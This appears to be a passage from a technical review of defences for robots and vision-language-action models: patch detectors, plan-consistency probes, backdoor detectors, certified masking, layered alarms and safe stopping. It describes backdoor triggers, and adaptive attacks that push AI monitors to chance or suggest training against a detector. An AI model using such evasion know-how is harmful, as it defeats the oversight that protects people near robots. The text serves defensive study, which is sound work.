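The researchers also tested the defence on a real WidowX arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl. OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defence on, the monitor detected the attack in all 20 trials and the arm completed the task in 16. That improvement is too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one task and one patch. With only 20 trials, the true detection rate could also be as low as 86 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

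### Could an attacker evade the check?

Wang and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on OpenVLA. In one, the attacker penalised any change to the features of the robot's own arm. In the other, the attacker knew the detector and added its score to the objective:

$$\text{minimise}\quad L_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,D_{PV}$$

With a small $\lambda$, the patch disrupted the task but the monitor detected it. Using a large $\lambda$ made the patch harder to detect, but it then did little more damage than random noise. This trade-off favors the defender, which makes the case for the method stronger than high AUROC values alone would.

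This evidence is still limited because both tests adapted the same kind of patch and used one task suite. Carlini and Wagner also found with the randomised detector that a different formula can succeed where an obvious one fails. A patch optimised from the start to redirect the arm, rather than to cause the largest possible error, might disturb the arm's features less.

The researchers acknowledge such a gap, since an attack on a particular task may change how the model perceives an object without affecting how it perceives the robot. For example, a patch could make the arm pick up a knife instead of a spoon while the arm's features still match those predicted from its joint angles. The researchers expect such attacks to require detailed knowledge of the task and to transfer poorly to other tasks. That would make them rarer, but it gives little protection to a warehouse where a thousand arms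 perform the same task.

The check also relies on genuine joint angles and correct calibration. If the camera is knocked 5 degrees out of position, the monitor distinguishes its frames from normal ones with an AUROC of about 0.95, so an alarm could mean either an attack or a displaced camera. Changes in lighting and background caused much less trouble, and the AUROC for attacks stayed above 0.90 without retraining.

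The delivery robot could not use this check directly, because its forward-facing camera rarely shows the robot itself. It could instead compare the model's estimate of the kerb with the lidar's, as above.

### Comparing a model's plan with its instruction

A VLA model that writes a plan before it acts gives a monitor something else to check. Trinh and colleagues tested such a monitor on DeepThinkVLA, the planning model in their experiments. They call it a plan-action consistency probe, although its score measures how well the plan matches the user's instruction:

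$$s = 0.5\,S_{\text{object}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{direction}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{gripper}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{syntax}}$$

The four terms measure whether the plan names the right object, moves in the right direction, opens or closes the gripper as required, and has the expected form. A low score triggers the alarm.

In the test, the attacker could alter the plan's text. Replacing the tomato sauce in the plan with another object chosen at random was easy to detect, with an AUROC of 0.996. When an adaptive attacker put the name of the correct object back into the corrupted plan, the AUROC fell to 0.493, about chance. In live runs, the probe flagged 98.9 per cent of the simple swaps but only 5.5 per cent of the adaptive ones, even though both reduced task success by 8 percentage points. It also flagged 6.3 per cent of clean runs.

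An attacker who also corrected the plan's direction and form reduced the AUROC to 0.259, meaning corrupted plans usually looked more consistent than genuine ones. If an engineer reversed the alarm rule in response, the attacker could return to the version of the attack that scored near chance.

The probe did little better on altered images than on altered text. Its AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.69 for adversarial perturbations and 0.46 for strong random noise. The researchers explain that the plan and the action shift together because both come from the same altered image features. The average score moved by at most 0.022 from its clean value of 0.867, so the plan still matched the instruction even though the arm failed more often.

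The main difference between the probe and the check on joint angles is that the plan is another output of the attacked model, not an independent measurement. The first premise of the case against detection therefore still applies.

Trinh and colleagues also combined the probe with a monitor for unusual actions and found that no weighting of the two raised task success under attack. Alarms could only lower the score, because a run counted as successful only if the arm completed the task without one. With equal weights, success under attack fell from 49.8 to 42.2 per cent. This drop measures how many runs the alarms interrupted that would otherwise have succeeded, but not how much harm they prevented by stopping the others.

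### Backdoors that wait for a trigger

Backdoors are harder for an image detector to find, because the trigger may be an ordinary object and each resulting movement may look normal. *TMT* (2026) presents a detector that monitors the VLA model's internal calculations instead. The detector learns only from runs without a trigger and needs neither a description of the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

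The detector has two parts, and either can raise the alarm. One learns to reproduce the features that enter the main network, given those from the previous step. As with the autoencoders described earlier, a large error means that the features are unfamiliar. The other learns how the features normally change from one layer of the network to the next. If $H_\ell$ is the set of features at layer $\ell$, it predicts

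$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ is the usual size of the change. The prediction error is in effect a residual inside the model.

The researchers trained the detector on three LIBERO tasks and tested it on seven others, using three published backdoors:

| Backdoor | Trigger | Effect | Triggered runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
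| BadVLA | White patch | Task fails | 100% | 0.57% |
| GoBA | A physical box | Robot pursues the attacker's goal | 83.4% | 8.57% |
| DropVLA | The word "carefully" and a red dot | Gripper opens | 73.6% | 0% |

Detecting strange behaviour is not enough, as GoBA shows. Under this attack, the robot reaches for and grasps an object as it would in normal work, but does so for the attacker. ReDiffuser, an anomaly detector, caught every BadVLA run but only 15 per cent of GoBA runs. *TMT* did much better on GoBA, but raised a false alarm in about one normal run in 12.

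The results on new tasks depend mainly on the detector's layer-to-layer part. For DropVLA, this part caught 73.6 per cent of triggered runs by itself, while the other part caught 15.2 per cent. But the detector selects which pair of layers to monitor after confirming a backdoor incident on a familiar task. A robot that encounters its first trigger during an unfamiliar task might therefore have much weaker protection than the table suggests.

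In a test on a real robot arm with GoBA, the detector caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms on two new tasks. RND, an older and simpler method that monitored only the robot's state, did equally well, which suggests that the test was too easy to separate them. All three backdoors predate the detector. To evade the detector, an attacker who controls the training could add its scores to the training objective, as Carlini and Wagner added a detector to their own objective.

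Once an engineer knows the trigger, retraining can largely remove the behaviour. The researchers trained a copy of each model to take the same action with the trigger as without it. The success rate with the trigger present rose from almost zero to between 92 and 96 per cent. This repair needs images that contain the trigger, so the trigger must be detected first.

### Masking every possible patch

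Masking offers a way to limit a patch's influence without recognising it. Lu and colleagues cover the image with one mask at a time, in enough positions that at least one mask hides any patch up to a given size. If square masks with sides of $M$ pixels are $s$ pixels apart, they are certain to cover a patch with sides of up to

$$P = M - s + 1$$

pixels. For example, 75-pixel masks placed every 37 pixels cover any patch up to 39 pixels wide.

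Because the defender does not know which mask hides the patch, the method applies one mask and records the action that the model proposes. It then adds each of the other masks in turn and checks that the action hardly changes. One of these second masks must hide the patch, and with that mask added, the model proposes exactly what it would have proposed without an attack. An action that passes every comparison is therefore close to what the model would propose without the patch's influence.

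This argument does not depend on what the patch looks like or what the attacker knows, so it avoids the contest between detectors and adaptive attackers. A run receives a certificate when every decision in it passes.

The certificate shows only that the model's proposed actions are consistent. They may be consistently wrong, for example if the masks hide the cup that the arm should pick up. Lu and colleagues can guarantee that a certified run completes its task only by assuming that the model still succeeds with parts of the image hidden.

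In simulation, with patches present, the four models tested completed 84 to 94 per cent of tasks on average. The share completed with a certificate ranged from 62 per cent for π0 to 94 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA. On a real robot arm, the patch reduced success from 9 trials in 10 to 4. The defence raised it to 6, including 3 with a certificate, but two extra successes in ten trials could easily be chance.

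A missing certificate is also an unreliable sign of an attack, because the researchers set the permitted disagreement so that up to half of all clean runs could fail to qualify. A looser setting would certify more clean runs, but it would also allow a certified action to differ more from the patch-free one.

The size limit is harder to keep when a robot moves. If the delivery robot's camera has a focal length of 200 pixels, a 10 cm sticker is 20 pixels wide at a distance of 1 m. When the robot comes within about half a metre, the sticker is more than 39 pixels wide and the guarantee no longer applies.

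The comparisons also take time. A grid of 8 by 8 masks requires at least 65 runs of the model for each certified decision, and up to about 4,160 if the early candidates fail. If no candidate passes, the algorithm still returns the action with the smallest measured disagreement and marks it as uncertified. The robot then needs a separate rule for whether to carry out that action.

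## Combining the layers into one verdict

A layer is a monitor for one part of the control loop: sensor signals, physical motion, actuator commands or model inputs. The delivery robot can have all four layers, but it can only drive on or stop. Its software therefore needs a rule for turning four outputs into one verdict when they disagree, for example when only the satellite check raises an alarm.

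### The argument for layers

The case for using several layers has three premises:

1. Each layer detects attacks that the others miss.
2. An attacker therefore has to evade all of them.
3. Evading all of them at once is harder than evading one, or forces the attacker to weaken the attack.

Suppose the robot has one kind of check in each layer. Two antennas test where the satellite signals come from. CUSUM tests compare position and turning rate with the motion the controller commanded. The steering unit authenticates the commands it receives. The software compares the camera's estimate of the kerb distance with the lidar's.

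| Attack | Sensor signals | Physical motion | Actuator commands | Model inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One transmitter makes the position jump 3 m | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One transmitter shifts the position at 5 cm/s | Yes | No | No | No |
| Intruder changes the steering command by 10° | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone jams the steering at 10° | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sticker moves the apparent kerb | No | No | No | Yes |
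| Sticker changes what a road sign seems to say | No | No | No | No |

The table mostly supports the claim that layers complement each other. Authentication detects no attack in the table that the motion tests miss, but it blocks a forged command before the wheels move. The sticker on the road sign gets past all four layers.

Having to evade every layer hinders an attacker less than it seems to, because most layers do not respond to a given attack. A spoofer who shifts the position by 5 cm a second has to defeat only the two antennas, for example by using several transmitters. Three of the six attacks trigger only one layer, so the other layers add no protection against them.

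Extra layers make evasion harder if they measure different physical quantities. A spoofer facing only the unsigned CUSUM can push the robot half a metre to the kerb in about four seconds. If another monitor compares the satellite fixes with the wheel track, the spoofer has to keep the push below about 1.7 cm/s, and the same distance takes 29 seconds. A better transmitter does not help the spoofer, because it has no effect on the wheel sensors.

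Combining detectors that share an input adds much less protection. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested three combinations of defences for image classifiers. Two used components chosen to work well together, and the third joined unrelated detectors. An adaptive attacker fooled all three with small changes to the images, and images that fooled one detector could also fool another.

Trinh and colleagues found a similar limit when they joined their check of a VLA model's written plan, the plan monitor, to an action monitor:

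$$s = \alpha(1-\phi) + (1-\alpha)\psi$$

Here $\phi$ is the plan monitor's score, $\psi$ measures how unusual the action is, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Under attack, the model completed 48.8 per cent of its tasks without an alarm with only the plan monitor running, and 42.2 per cent with only the action monitor. Combining them with $\alpha = 0.25$ did worse than either alone, at 36.7 per cent.

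The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations. The researchers aimed for false alarms in 8 per cent of clean runs, but the single monitors stopped under 4 per cent of them and the combinations stopped 8.5 to 9.5 per cent. Even so, there is good reason to expect little benefit from combining the monitors, because both depend on the same altered image.

### Several layers, one falsified sensor

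Suppose three of the robot's monitors use its position estimate. One runs the CUSUM test on each satellite fix, another uses a map to check that the robot is on the pavement, and a third enforces a lower speed near road crossings. A spoofer shifts the fixes slowly, and the robot steers towards the kerb while its estimate stays in the middle of the pavement. The residuals are too small to trigger the CUSUM test, the map check passes, and the speed check applies the limit for the wrong place. The attacker has to defeat only the CUSUM test, because the other two monitors have no independent evidence of the robot's position.

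Agreement between monitors can also be misleading when they share a sensor. If a reflection moves the position fix three metres sideways, the CUSUM test raises an alarm and the map check places the robot in the road, so both monitors indicate an attack when there is none.

A monitor that uses a different sensor may still depend on the vehicle's position estimate. Xu and colleagues describe software that uses this estimate to choose which part of the camera image to search for a traffic light. A false position can make the software pick the wrong light even though the image is genuine. In an experiment on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues shifted a car's position estimate by less than a metre. In one case, the prediction module then wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

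Monitors can also share a weakness in their models. In *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) review 96 papers on robots controlled by large AI models. They warn that if one language model checks another, the same malicious instruction may get past both. They recommend *asymmetric monitoring*, in which the monitor fails under different conditions from the model it checks. An engineer should therefore count how many measurements and models an attacker has to defeat separately, not how many monitors there are.

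### Three ways to combine alarms

The simplest rule is to stop the robot or vehicle if any layer raises an alarm. The combined false-alarm rate is then at most the sum of the separate rates, whether or not the layers are independent. The improvement in detection, however, does depend on independence. Three layers that each miss 20 per cent of attacks will together miss only 0.8 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 20 per cent if they all miss the same attacks.

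Another rule is to stop only if at least two layers raise an alarm. This makes false alarms rare if the layers' false alarms have separate causes, but it misses every attack that only one layer detects. In the table above, it would catch only the three-metre jump and the 10-degree steering command. It also makes the attacker's task easier, because an attack can set off one layer without causing a stop.

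A weighted sum uses more of the evidence. Let $a_i$ be the output of layer $i$. If the outputs are independent of each other during an attack, and also when there is no attack, then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid a)}{P(\text{no attack}\mid a)} = \log\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(a_i\mid \text{attack})}{P(a_i\mid \text{no attack})}$$

Each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable that output is during an attack than without one.

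Suppose an attack begins once every 10,000 hours and each layer raises one false alarm every 110 hours. An attack then begins in one of every 3.6 million ten-second intervals, so the base-10 log odds of an attack start at −6.6. An alarm from a position monitor that detects 90 per cent of attacks adds 4.6. An alarm in the same interval from a second layer, which detects half of all attacks, adds 4.3. The total is 2.3, or odds of about 200 to 1 in favour of an attack. If the second layer raises no alarm, that subtracts only 0.3, because the layer misses half of all attacks. The total is then −2.3, or odds of about 200 to 1 against an attack.

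These odds depend heavily on the two layers' false alarms being independent. If 1 per cent of the position monitor's false alarms also trigger the other layer, that layer's alarm adds only 1.7 to the base-10 log odds instead of 4.3, and the odds fall from 200 to 1 in favour of an attack to 2 to 1 against.

A weighted sum can also use scores below the alarm thresholds. Suppose an attack typically shifts a layer's score by 3 sigma. A score of 2.5 sigma is then about 20 times as probable during an attack as without one. Two independent layers with that score multiply the odds of an attack by about 400, although neither would trigger a 3-sigma alarm.

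Repeated alerts from one layer need similar care, because a long glass façade can cause dozens of false alerts in a row. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) models each component as having a hidden state, either attacked or not attacked. The chance of an alert depends on that state and on whether the previous check produced an alert. If an alert persists from one check to the next with a probability of 0.99 during an attack and 0.90 without one, each repetition multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.1.

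According to the paper, engineers can hardly estimate how often a detector misses attacks because they lack representative attack data. This is the main weakness of weighted sums. An adaptive attacker makes it worse by choosing attacks that the layers usually miss, which makes the weights wrong.

### Why most alarms are false

The CUSUM's guaranteed interval between false alarms is 110 hours under Gaussian noise. At that rate, if the robot is attacked once in 10,000 operating hours, it raises about 91 false alarms for each attack. Even if it detects every attack, only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real.

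*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) described this problem for computer networks. It considered a site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion affects ten records. If a detector catches all 20 attack records and wrongly flags one normal record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2 per cent are real. The robot produces a similar number of residuals (864,000 in 24 hours of driving), but attacks on it are more than 800 times rarer.

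Axelsson expected that so many false alarms would teach a security officer to ignore all alarms. He mentions old advice to defeat electronic alarm systems during the day, when staff are used to false alarms. An attacker could similarly trigger harmless alarms on a robot until its operator switches the monitor off.

The combination rule changes these figures greatly:

| Rule | False alarms in 10,000 hours | Share of alarms that are real, if the rule catches every attack |
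|---|---|---|
| One layer | 91 | 1.1% |
| Any of three layers | 273 | 0.4% |
| Two layers agree within 10 seconds, separate causes | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| Two layers agree within 10 seconds, 1% of false alarms share a cause | 0.9 | 52% |

To calculate the figure for agreement, let $\lambda$ be each layer's false-alarm rate and $w$ the time allowed between their alarms. Either layer can raise its alarm first, so independent false alarms coincide at a rate of

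$$2\lambda^2 w = 2 \times \left(\frac{1}{110}\right)^2 \times \frac{1}{360} \text{ per hour}$$

or once in about 2 million hours. If 1 per cent of false alarms have a cause that triggers both layers, those alone produce one joint false alarm in 11,000 hours. Such causes are easy to find. A glass façade reflects satellite signals and laser pulses, and a pothole jolts the gyroscope while it blurs the camera image.

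In this example, shared causes matter more than coincidence unless they cause fewer than about one in 20,000 false alarms. An engineer would need over 2 million hours of driving to collect 20,000 false alarms from one layer, so the 2-million-hour figure is hardly testable.

If the noise model is right, a single layer could achieve a similar result more simply. Raising the CUSUM threshold from 8 to 10.4 extends its guaranteed false-alarm interval to over 10,000 hours and delays the alarm by about a third of a second. But a façade can push the sum past the higher threshold too. A layer that uses another sensor offers some protection when the noise model is wrong.

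*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers still have no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate, and recommends analysing false positives as closely as true positives. In a robot with several layers, an engineer would use that analysis to find causes of false alarms that the layers share.

The base rate also varies by place. If the same robot, with the same detector, worked where spoofing occurred once in 100 hours, just over half of a single layer's alarms would be real.

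### How a sensor error reaches the wheels

A false measurement does harm only if its effect gets through the rest of the software. Zhang and colleagues trace that effect with a *System Error Propagation Graph*. Its nodes are physical attacks, errors in software modules, and consequences such as braking or a collision. Each arrow between nodes has a condition that an error must meet to spread along it. Each node's grades include the error's precision, continuity and intensity.

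Suppose a sticker on a wall makes the robot's camera model detect a pedestrian who is not there, in 70 per cent of frames. The graph's rules give this route:

1. At 70 per cent, the camera error has medium continuity.
2. The software combines the camera's output with the lidar's, which shows an empty pavement. The error continues only if the camera dominates the combined result.
3. The tracking module fills in the missing frames, which raises the continuity to high.
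4. The prediction module may extrapolate a pedestrian at medium distance into one who will soon be in the way.
5. The planner brakes if the false pedestrian is, or soon will be, close to the robot's path.

An attacker needs precision to put the error where it matters, since a false pedestrian two metres to the side of the path does not stop the robot. The attack also needs continuity to outlast the software's own corrections, because a Kalman filter or tracker recovers from one bad frame. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which sustaining a prediction error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

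If an attacker introduces an error small enough to pass for an ordinary fault, it may not change the motion much. Making the error larger increases its effect but also makes it easier for a monitor to detect, because it then exceeds typical faults.

Later modules can also turn a crude error into a serious one. In recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched a nearby vehicle's label from car to motorcycle. After half a second, the tracker discarded the car's track and history, and its predicted path disappeared. An attacker would not need to control the vehicle's apparent position to cause this.

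The graph helps an engineer decide where to put each layer. Checks on raw signals limit the error at its source. Consistency checks rely on the error being imprecise or intermittent. Checks on the control software come last and apply to almost any attack, but Zhang and colleagues consider them effective only against large or persistent deviations.

Two experts drew each graph by hand and then reconciled their versions. In a pilot study, 15 researchers each reviewed the graph of an attack they knew well. On each measure of correctness, at least 90 per cent rated the graph correct or largely correct, but only 53 per cent approved of how it represented uncertainty. The graph can show a route an error could take and what might block it, but not how often an error gets through.

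### Attacks that never faced sensor fusion

Zhang and colleagues' survey includes 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only 4 of which had been evaluated on systems that use sensor fusion. An attack that removes a pedestrian from the lidar data may achieve nothing if the camera still detects the pedestrian. A high success rate against one sensor is therefore weak evidence that the attack would cause a crash.

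Without tests, we can't conclude that fusion stops the other 55 attacks. Zhang and colleagues cite one attack that falsifies only the lidar data but makes it dominate the combined result, and another that uses a physical object to deceive the camera and lidar together. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that fusion can amplify an attack's effect, as happened in the take-over attack on Baidu Apollo's localisation.

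The same gap weakens claims about defences. If a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks that fusion would have stopped anyway, it prevents little harm. The attacks that survive fusion matter most, and they may look quite different from the ones in the test.

An earlier survey, *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), found that only 16 of 63 works on attacks and defences evaluated how the whole vehicle drove. Testing on a simplified pipeline can give the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo does not predict the path of an object moving too slowly. An attack that depends on a false prediction for a parked car would therefore fail on Apollo, even if it worked on a researcher's own chain of models.

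### What test scores leave out

AUROC averages a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, but a robot uses only one. For example, two detectors could both have an AUROC of 0.99 and check one image a second. Detector A's scores for clean and attacked images are normally distributed with the same spread. Detector B scores 98 per cent of attacked images above every clean one, and its scores for the remaining 2 per cent are indistinguishable from those of clean images. At a threshold that allows one false alarm in 110 hours, A catches about 10 per cent of attacked images and B catches 98 per cent.

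In real data, AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate can rank attacks in opposite orders. Trinh and colleagues' plan monitor had an AUROC of 0.673 against the weakest version of one image attack and 0.637 against the strongest. But at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, it detected 28 per cent of the weakest attacks and 38 per cent of the strongest.

Error rates counted per frame rather than per mission don't show how the errors are grouped. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of frames, and a five-minute delivery contains 3,000. About 95 per cent of deliveries will include a false alarm if the errors are scattered at random, but only about 3 per cent will if they come in bursts of 100 frames. Similarly, a monitor that flags 90 per cent of attacked frames might catch every attack or completely miss one in ten.

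A combined system also needs to be tested against an attacker who adapts to all its layers at once. Trinh and colleagues attacked the action monitor and the model together, which lowered both the detection rate and the share of tasks completed without an alarm. They did not adapt the attack to the plan monitor at the same time, so a stronger attack on the combined system may exist.

A badly chosen comparison can make a combination look better than it is. In one version of their test, Trinh and colleagues left the plan monitor at a fixed threshold of 0.7, and combining it with the action monitor seemed to improve the result by 24.6 percentage points. But at that threshold, the plan monitor stopped 40 to 67 per cent of clean runs. After the researchers recalibrated both monitors, the combination did worse than the plan monitor alone.

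Gong and colleagues add that few studies measure how much a defence degrades the robot's normal work. Every extra layer can add false stops, so a gain in detection means little unless the study also measures this degradation.

### Systems that join the layers

Detectors already covered two layers in 2017, when RIDS distinguished sensor attacks from actuator attacks on a small wheeled robot. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a similar detector tested on two mobile robots. That detector identified signal interference, sensor spoofing, physical jamming and logic bombs (malicious code triggered by a set condition).

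More recent work includes the AI model but usually leaves out other parts of the loop. *ActFovea* (2026) checks whether a VLA model's images and actions remain consistent over time, and its tests include visual, temporal and action disturbances. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* covers more of a vehicle, with separate detectors for internal network traffic, messages between vehicles, manipulated model inputs and sensor timing. It places these detectors in one framework, but its stated contributions do not include testing them all together.

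*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* finds that robot monitors work separately in each layer, and that no published framework combines weak signals from the network, perception and control. Gong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about defences for robots controlled by large AI models. In their example, a monitor blocks a dangerous motion but leaves the poisoned model in place, so the model can produce another dangerous command in the next task.

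No system from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined sensor, actuator and model-input monitors and been evaluated against attacks on all three in the same test. Most of the evidence for complete layered systems therefore comes from tests of their parts, which cannot show how often the parts fail together.

A fleet operator could measure part of this without any attacks. If 100 robots each drive 10 hours a day, they accumulate 30,000 hours in a month. If the combined rule raises no false alarms in that time, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the average interval between them is at least 10,000 hours. If 1 per cent of false alarms share a cause, engineers should have about three joint false alarms to investigate that month. To confirm an interval of 2 million hours with the same confidence, the fleet would have to run for more than 16 years without a false alarm.

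## Safe states and the time left to reach them

An alarm prevents harm only if the machine can still reach a safe state. A *safe state* is a condition of the machine, in its present surroundings, in which the risk of harm is acceptably low. The surroundings matter because a delivery robot standing still is usually in a safe state on a wide pavement, but not on tram tracks.

### Switched off, stopped and safe

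Switching off a machine's power does not always make it safe. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, warns that gravity can still move an unpowered machine. For example, a load on a vertical axis can drop if nothing holds it up.

A person triggers an *emergency stop* to avert harm, and the machine needs time and space to respond. According to Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures*, users of the company's legged robot RBQ should allow up to about 1 m for a safety stop on flat ground, and more on slopes. A *protective stop* is similar, but a sensor triggers it. *Safety manual for robot*, which covers ABB's industrial arms, gives the example of a device that detects a person nearby. An attack monitor could trigger a stop in the same way.

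For self-driving cars, the SAE standard J3016 defines a *minimal risk condition* as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A minimal risk condition is not necessarily a safe state. A car that stops in its lane can meet the definition, and stopping there may be safer than driving on with a false position estimate, but the remaining risk can still be unacceptably high.

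The standard IEC 60204-1 classifies stops by what happens to the power:

| Stop category | Definition | Effect on the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators goes off immediately | It rolls on unless a mechanical brake engages |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power goes off | It brakes to a standstill and the motors lose power |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and the power stays on | It brakes to a standstill and the motors can hold it on a slope |

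Categories 1 and 2 require a controller that still works, which is uncertain during an attack. Werner and colleagues describe two versions of the category 1 stop. In the timed version, the drive starts to brake and cuts the power after a fixed delay. Nothing checks the braking during the delay, so a defective drive could accelerate instead. In the monitored version, the drive measures the deceleration and cuts the power if the deceleration leaves its permitted range.

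Suppose an intruder on the delivery robot's network replaces the braking command with an acceleration of 1 m/s². If a timed stop cuts the power after two seconds, the robot travels 4 m and reaches 3 m/s in that time. A monitored stop would cut the power almost immediately. The robot would then coast, so it also needs a brake that engages when it loses power.

### Four machines without an easy safe state

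A drone that loses power 50 m above a street falls for about three seconds and hits the ground at up to 31 m/s. Hovering is equivalent to a category 2 stop, but it lasts only as long as the battery and requires a correct position estimate. If a spoofer shifts the position the drone gets from satellite signals, the drone drifts while its software calculates that it is hovering in place. Landing straight down avoids both problems but could injure someone below. A drone may therefore have no safe state it can reach immediately, in which case its software has to plan a route to one, such as an empty roof.

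A car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. Around a bend or in fog, the driver may not see the stationary car from that far away. The hard shoulder is safer, but to reach it the car needs position and lane measurements that an attacker may have falsified.

If a robot arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, a category 2 stop would keep the hand trapped. OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety, uses the term *quasi-static contact* for contact in which the body part cannot move away. Cutting the power may not help either, because many arms have brakes that then lock the joints. The arm has to back away or become loose enough for the person to push it aside. But if the same arm is supporting a patient's injured leg, letting go could cause harm and holding still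 is safer. The joint angles and motor forces might be similar in both cases, so the software needs information about the arm's task to select the safer response.

A humanoid needs power to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting power to a 150-pound (68 kg) humanoid makes it fall, which may be more dangerous than the original hazard. If a rigid robot 1.7 m tall topples over, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. Kneeling or sitting down first would be safer, but that takes time and working balance sensors. The emergency stop on the four-legged RBQ robot makes all its joints strongly resist movement instead of going limp. This should soften a collapse, but the robot no longer accepts commands, so it cannot control where it falls.

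Safety standards do not yet fully cover robots that need active control to stay balanced. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is a committee draft, and it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public.

### "When in doubt, stop"

Despite these cases, stopping seems the obvious response to an alarm. As a general rule it depends on three premises:

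1. A stopped machine harms nobody.
2. The machine can stop using only the parts and measurements that it can still trust.
3. An attacker gains nothing from the stop.

The first premise is false for the drone, the car and the humanoid, and sometimes for the arm. It is nearly true for the delivery robot, which weighs 40 kg and moves at walking pace. The exceptions are places such as tram tracks, road crossings, and narrow pavements where a stopped robot would force a wheelchair user into the road. A map could mark these places, but the robot needs its position to use the map, and the attacker may have falsified that position. The robot could instead recognise crossings with its camera, or tram rails with a downward-facing sensor, without needing to know its position.

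The type of attack determines whether the machine can stop using only trusted parts. The delivery robot can brake in a straight line without a satellite position, so it can stop even if a spoofer has captured its receiver. If an intruder is altering actuator commands, a stop command sent over the same network may never reach the brakes. A separate wire to a mechanical brake solves that problem. For a drone, "return to base" is a poor response to satellite spoofing, because the drone would navigate home using the false position.

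The third premise fails whenever the attacker wants the machine to stop. A thief might halt the robot to take its parcel, and a protester or rival company might want to block a fleet. Provoking an alarm is also much easier than evading one, and making the detector more sensitive makes it easier still. A single false position fix that is one metre off sets off the CUSUM test immediately.

If ten robots an hour pass a hidden transmitter, and each stops until an operator has spent 15 minutes checking it, that one transmitter takes up the full time of two and a half operators. The company may be tempted to switch the monitor off, as it might with frequent false alarms.

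An attacker can also choose where the alarm occurs. If the robot spends 1 per cent of its time on road crossings, about 1 in 100 random false alarms will occur there, but an attacker can trigger every alarm there. A thief could wait until a drone was over a convenient field and then trigger a fail-safe landing of the kind Dash and colleagues observed.

An engineer should therefore ask whether each response would still be acceptable if an attacker could trigger it at will. For the delivery robot, stopping on an open pavement is acceptable because it usually only makes a parcel late. If an alarm occurs halfway across a road, where stopping is not acceptable, the robot should finish crossing at low speed before it stops, provided that it can detect the far kerb and the traffic without the suspect sensor.

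Because attackers can provoke alarms, "stop" should be replaced with a broader rule: move to the least dangerous condition the machine can reach using what it can still rely on. The robot must still respond to alarms, since an attacker could otherwise push it into traffic.

### When does an alarm come too late?

The *detection deadline* is the latest moment at which an alarm still leaves time to reach a safe state. Measured from the start of the attack, it is

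$$T_{\text{deadline}} = T_{\text{harm}} - T_{\text{safe}}$$

where $T_{\text{harm}}$ is the time at which the attack would cause harm and $T_{\text{safe}}$ is the time the machine needs to reach a safe state, including any delay in responding to the alarm.

A stealthy spoofer can push the delivery robot sideways at 0.13 m/s, which uses up the 0.5 m clearance in 3.8 seconds. The robot can brake at 2 m/s² in an emergency, but it normally stops at 0.5 m/s² to protect its load and the people walking behind it. A gentle stop from 1 m/s takes two seconds, so the alarm must come within 1.8 seconds of the push starting.

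This calculation assumes that the robot drifts at full speed until it stops, because its controller keeps steering by the false position. If the robot instead holds its heading while braking, its sideways speed falls with its forward speed. It then drifts 13 cm during the stop instead of 26 cm, which moves the deadline to about 2.8 seconds. The table below uses the first, more cautious assumption.

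Comparing satellite fixes with the wheel track can reveal this attack, but not quickly enough. After 1.8 seconds, the gap between them is only 0.24 m, or 1.7 times its normal standard deviation of 0.14 m. Noise alone exceeds that level in about one comparison in 11, so a robot that stopped for gaps this small would stop almost every second.

An average detection delay shorter than the deadline is not enough either, because some alarms take much longer than average. *OT-DETECT* (2026) gives a guarantee for CUSUM tests. To keep the probability of a late alarm at or below $\delta$, the number of measurements $d$ available before the deadline should be at least

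$$d \ge \frac{\theta h + \log(1/\delta)}{c_\theta}$$

Here $h$ is the alarm threshold, $\theta$ is a positive number chosen to minimize the bound, and $c_\theta$ describes how strongly the attack affects each measurement. A higher threshold or a weaker attack requires more measurements.

The robot's CUSUM, with an allowance of 1.3 and a threshold of 8, detects a 2-sigma shift after 1.1 seconds on average. According to the bound, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the alarm comes within 35 measurements, or 3.5 seconds. The bound is cautious, so the actual time needed for 99 per cent is somewhat shorter, but an average below the deadline does not guarantee that the alarm will come in time.

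### Tuning the detector to the deadline

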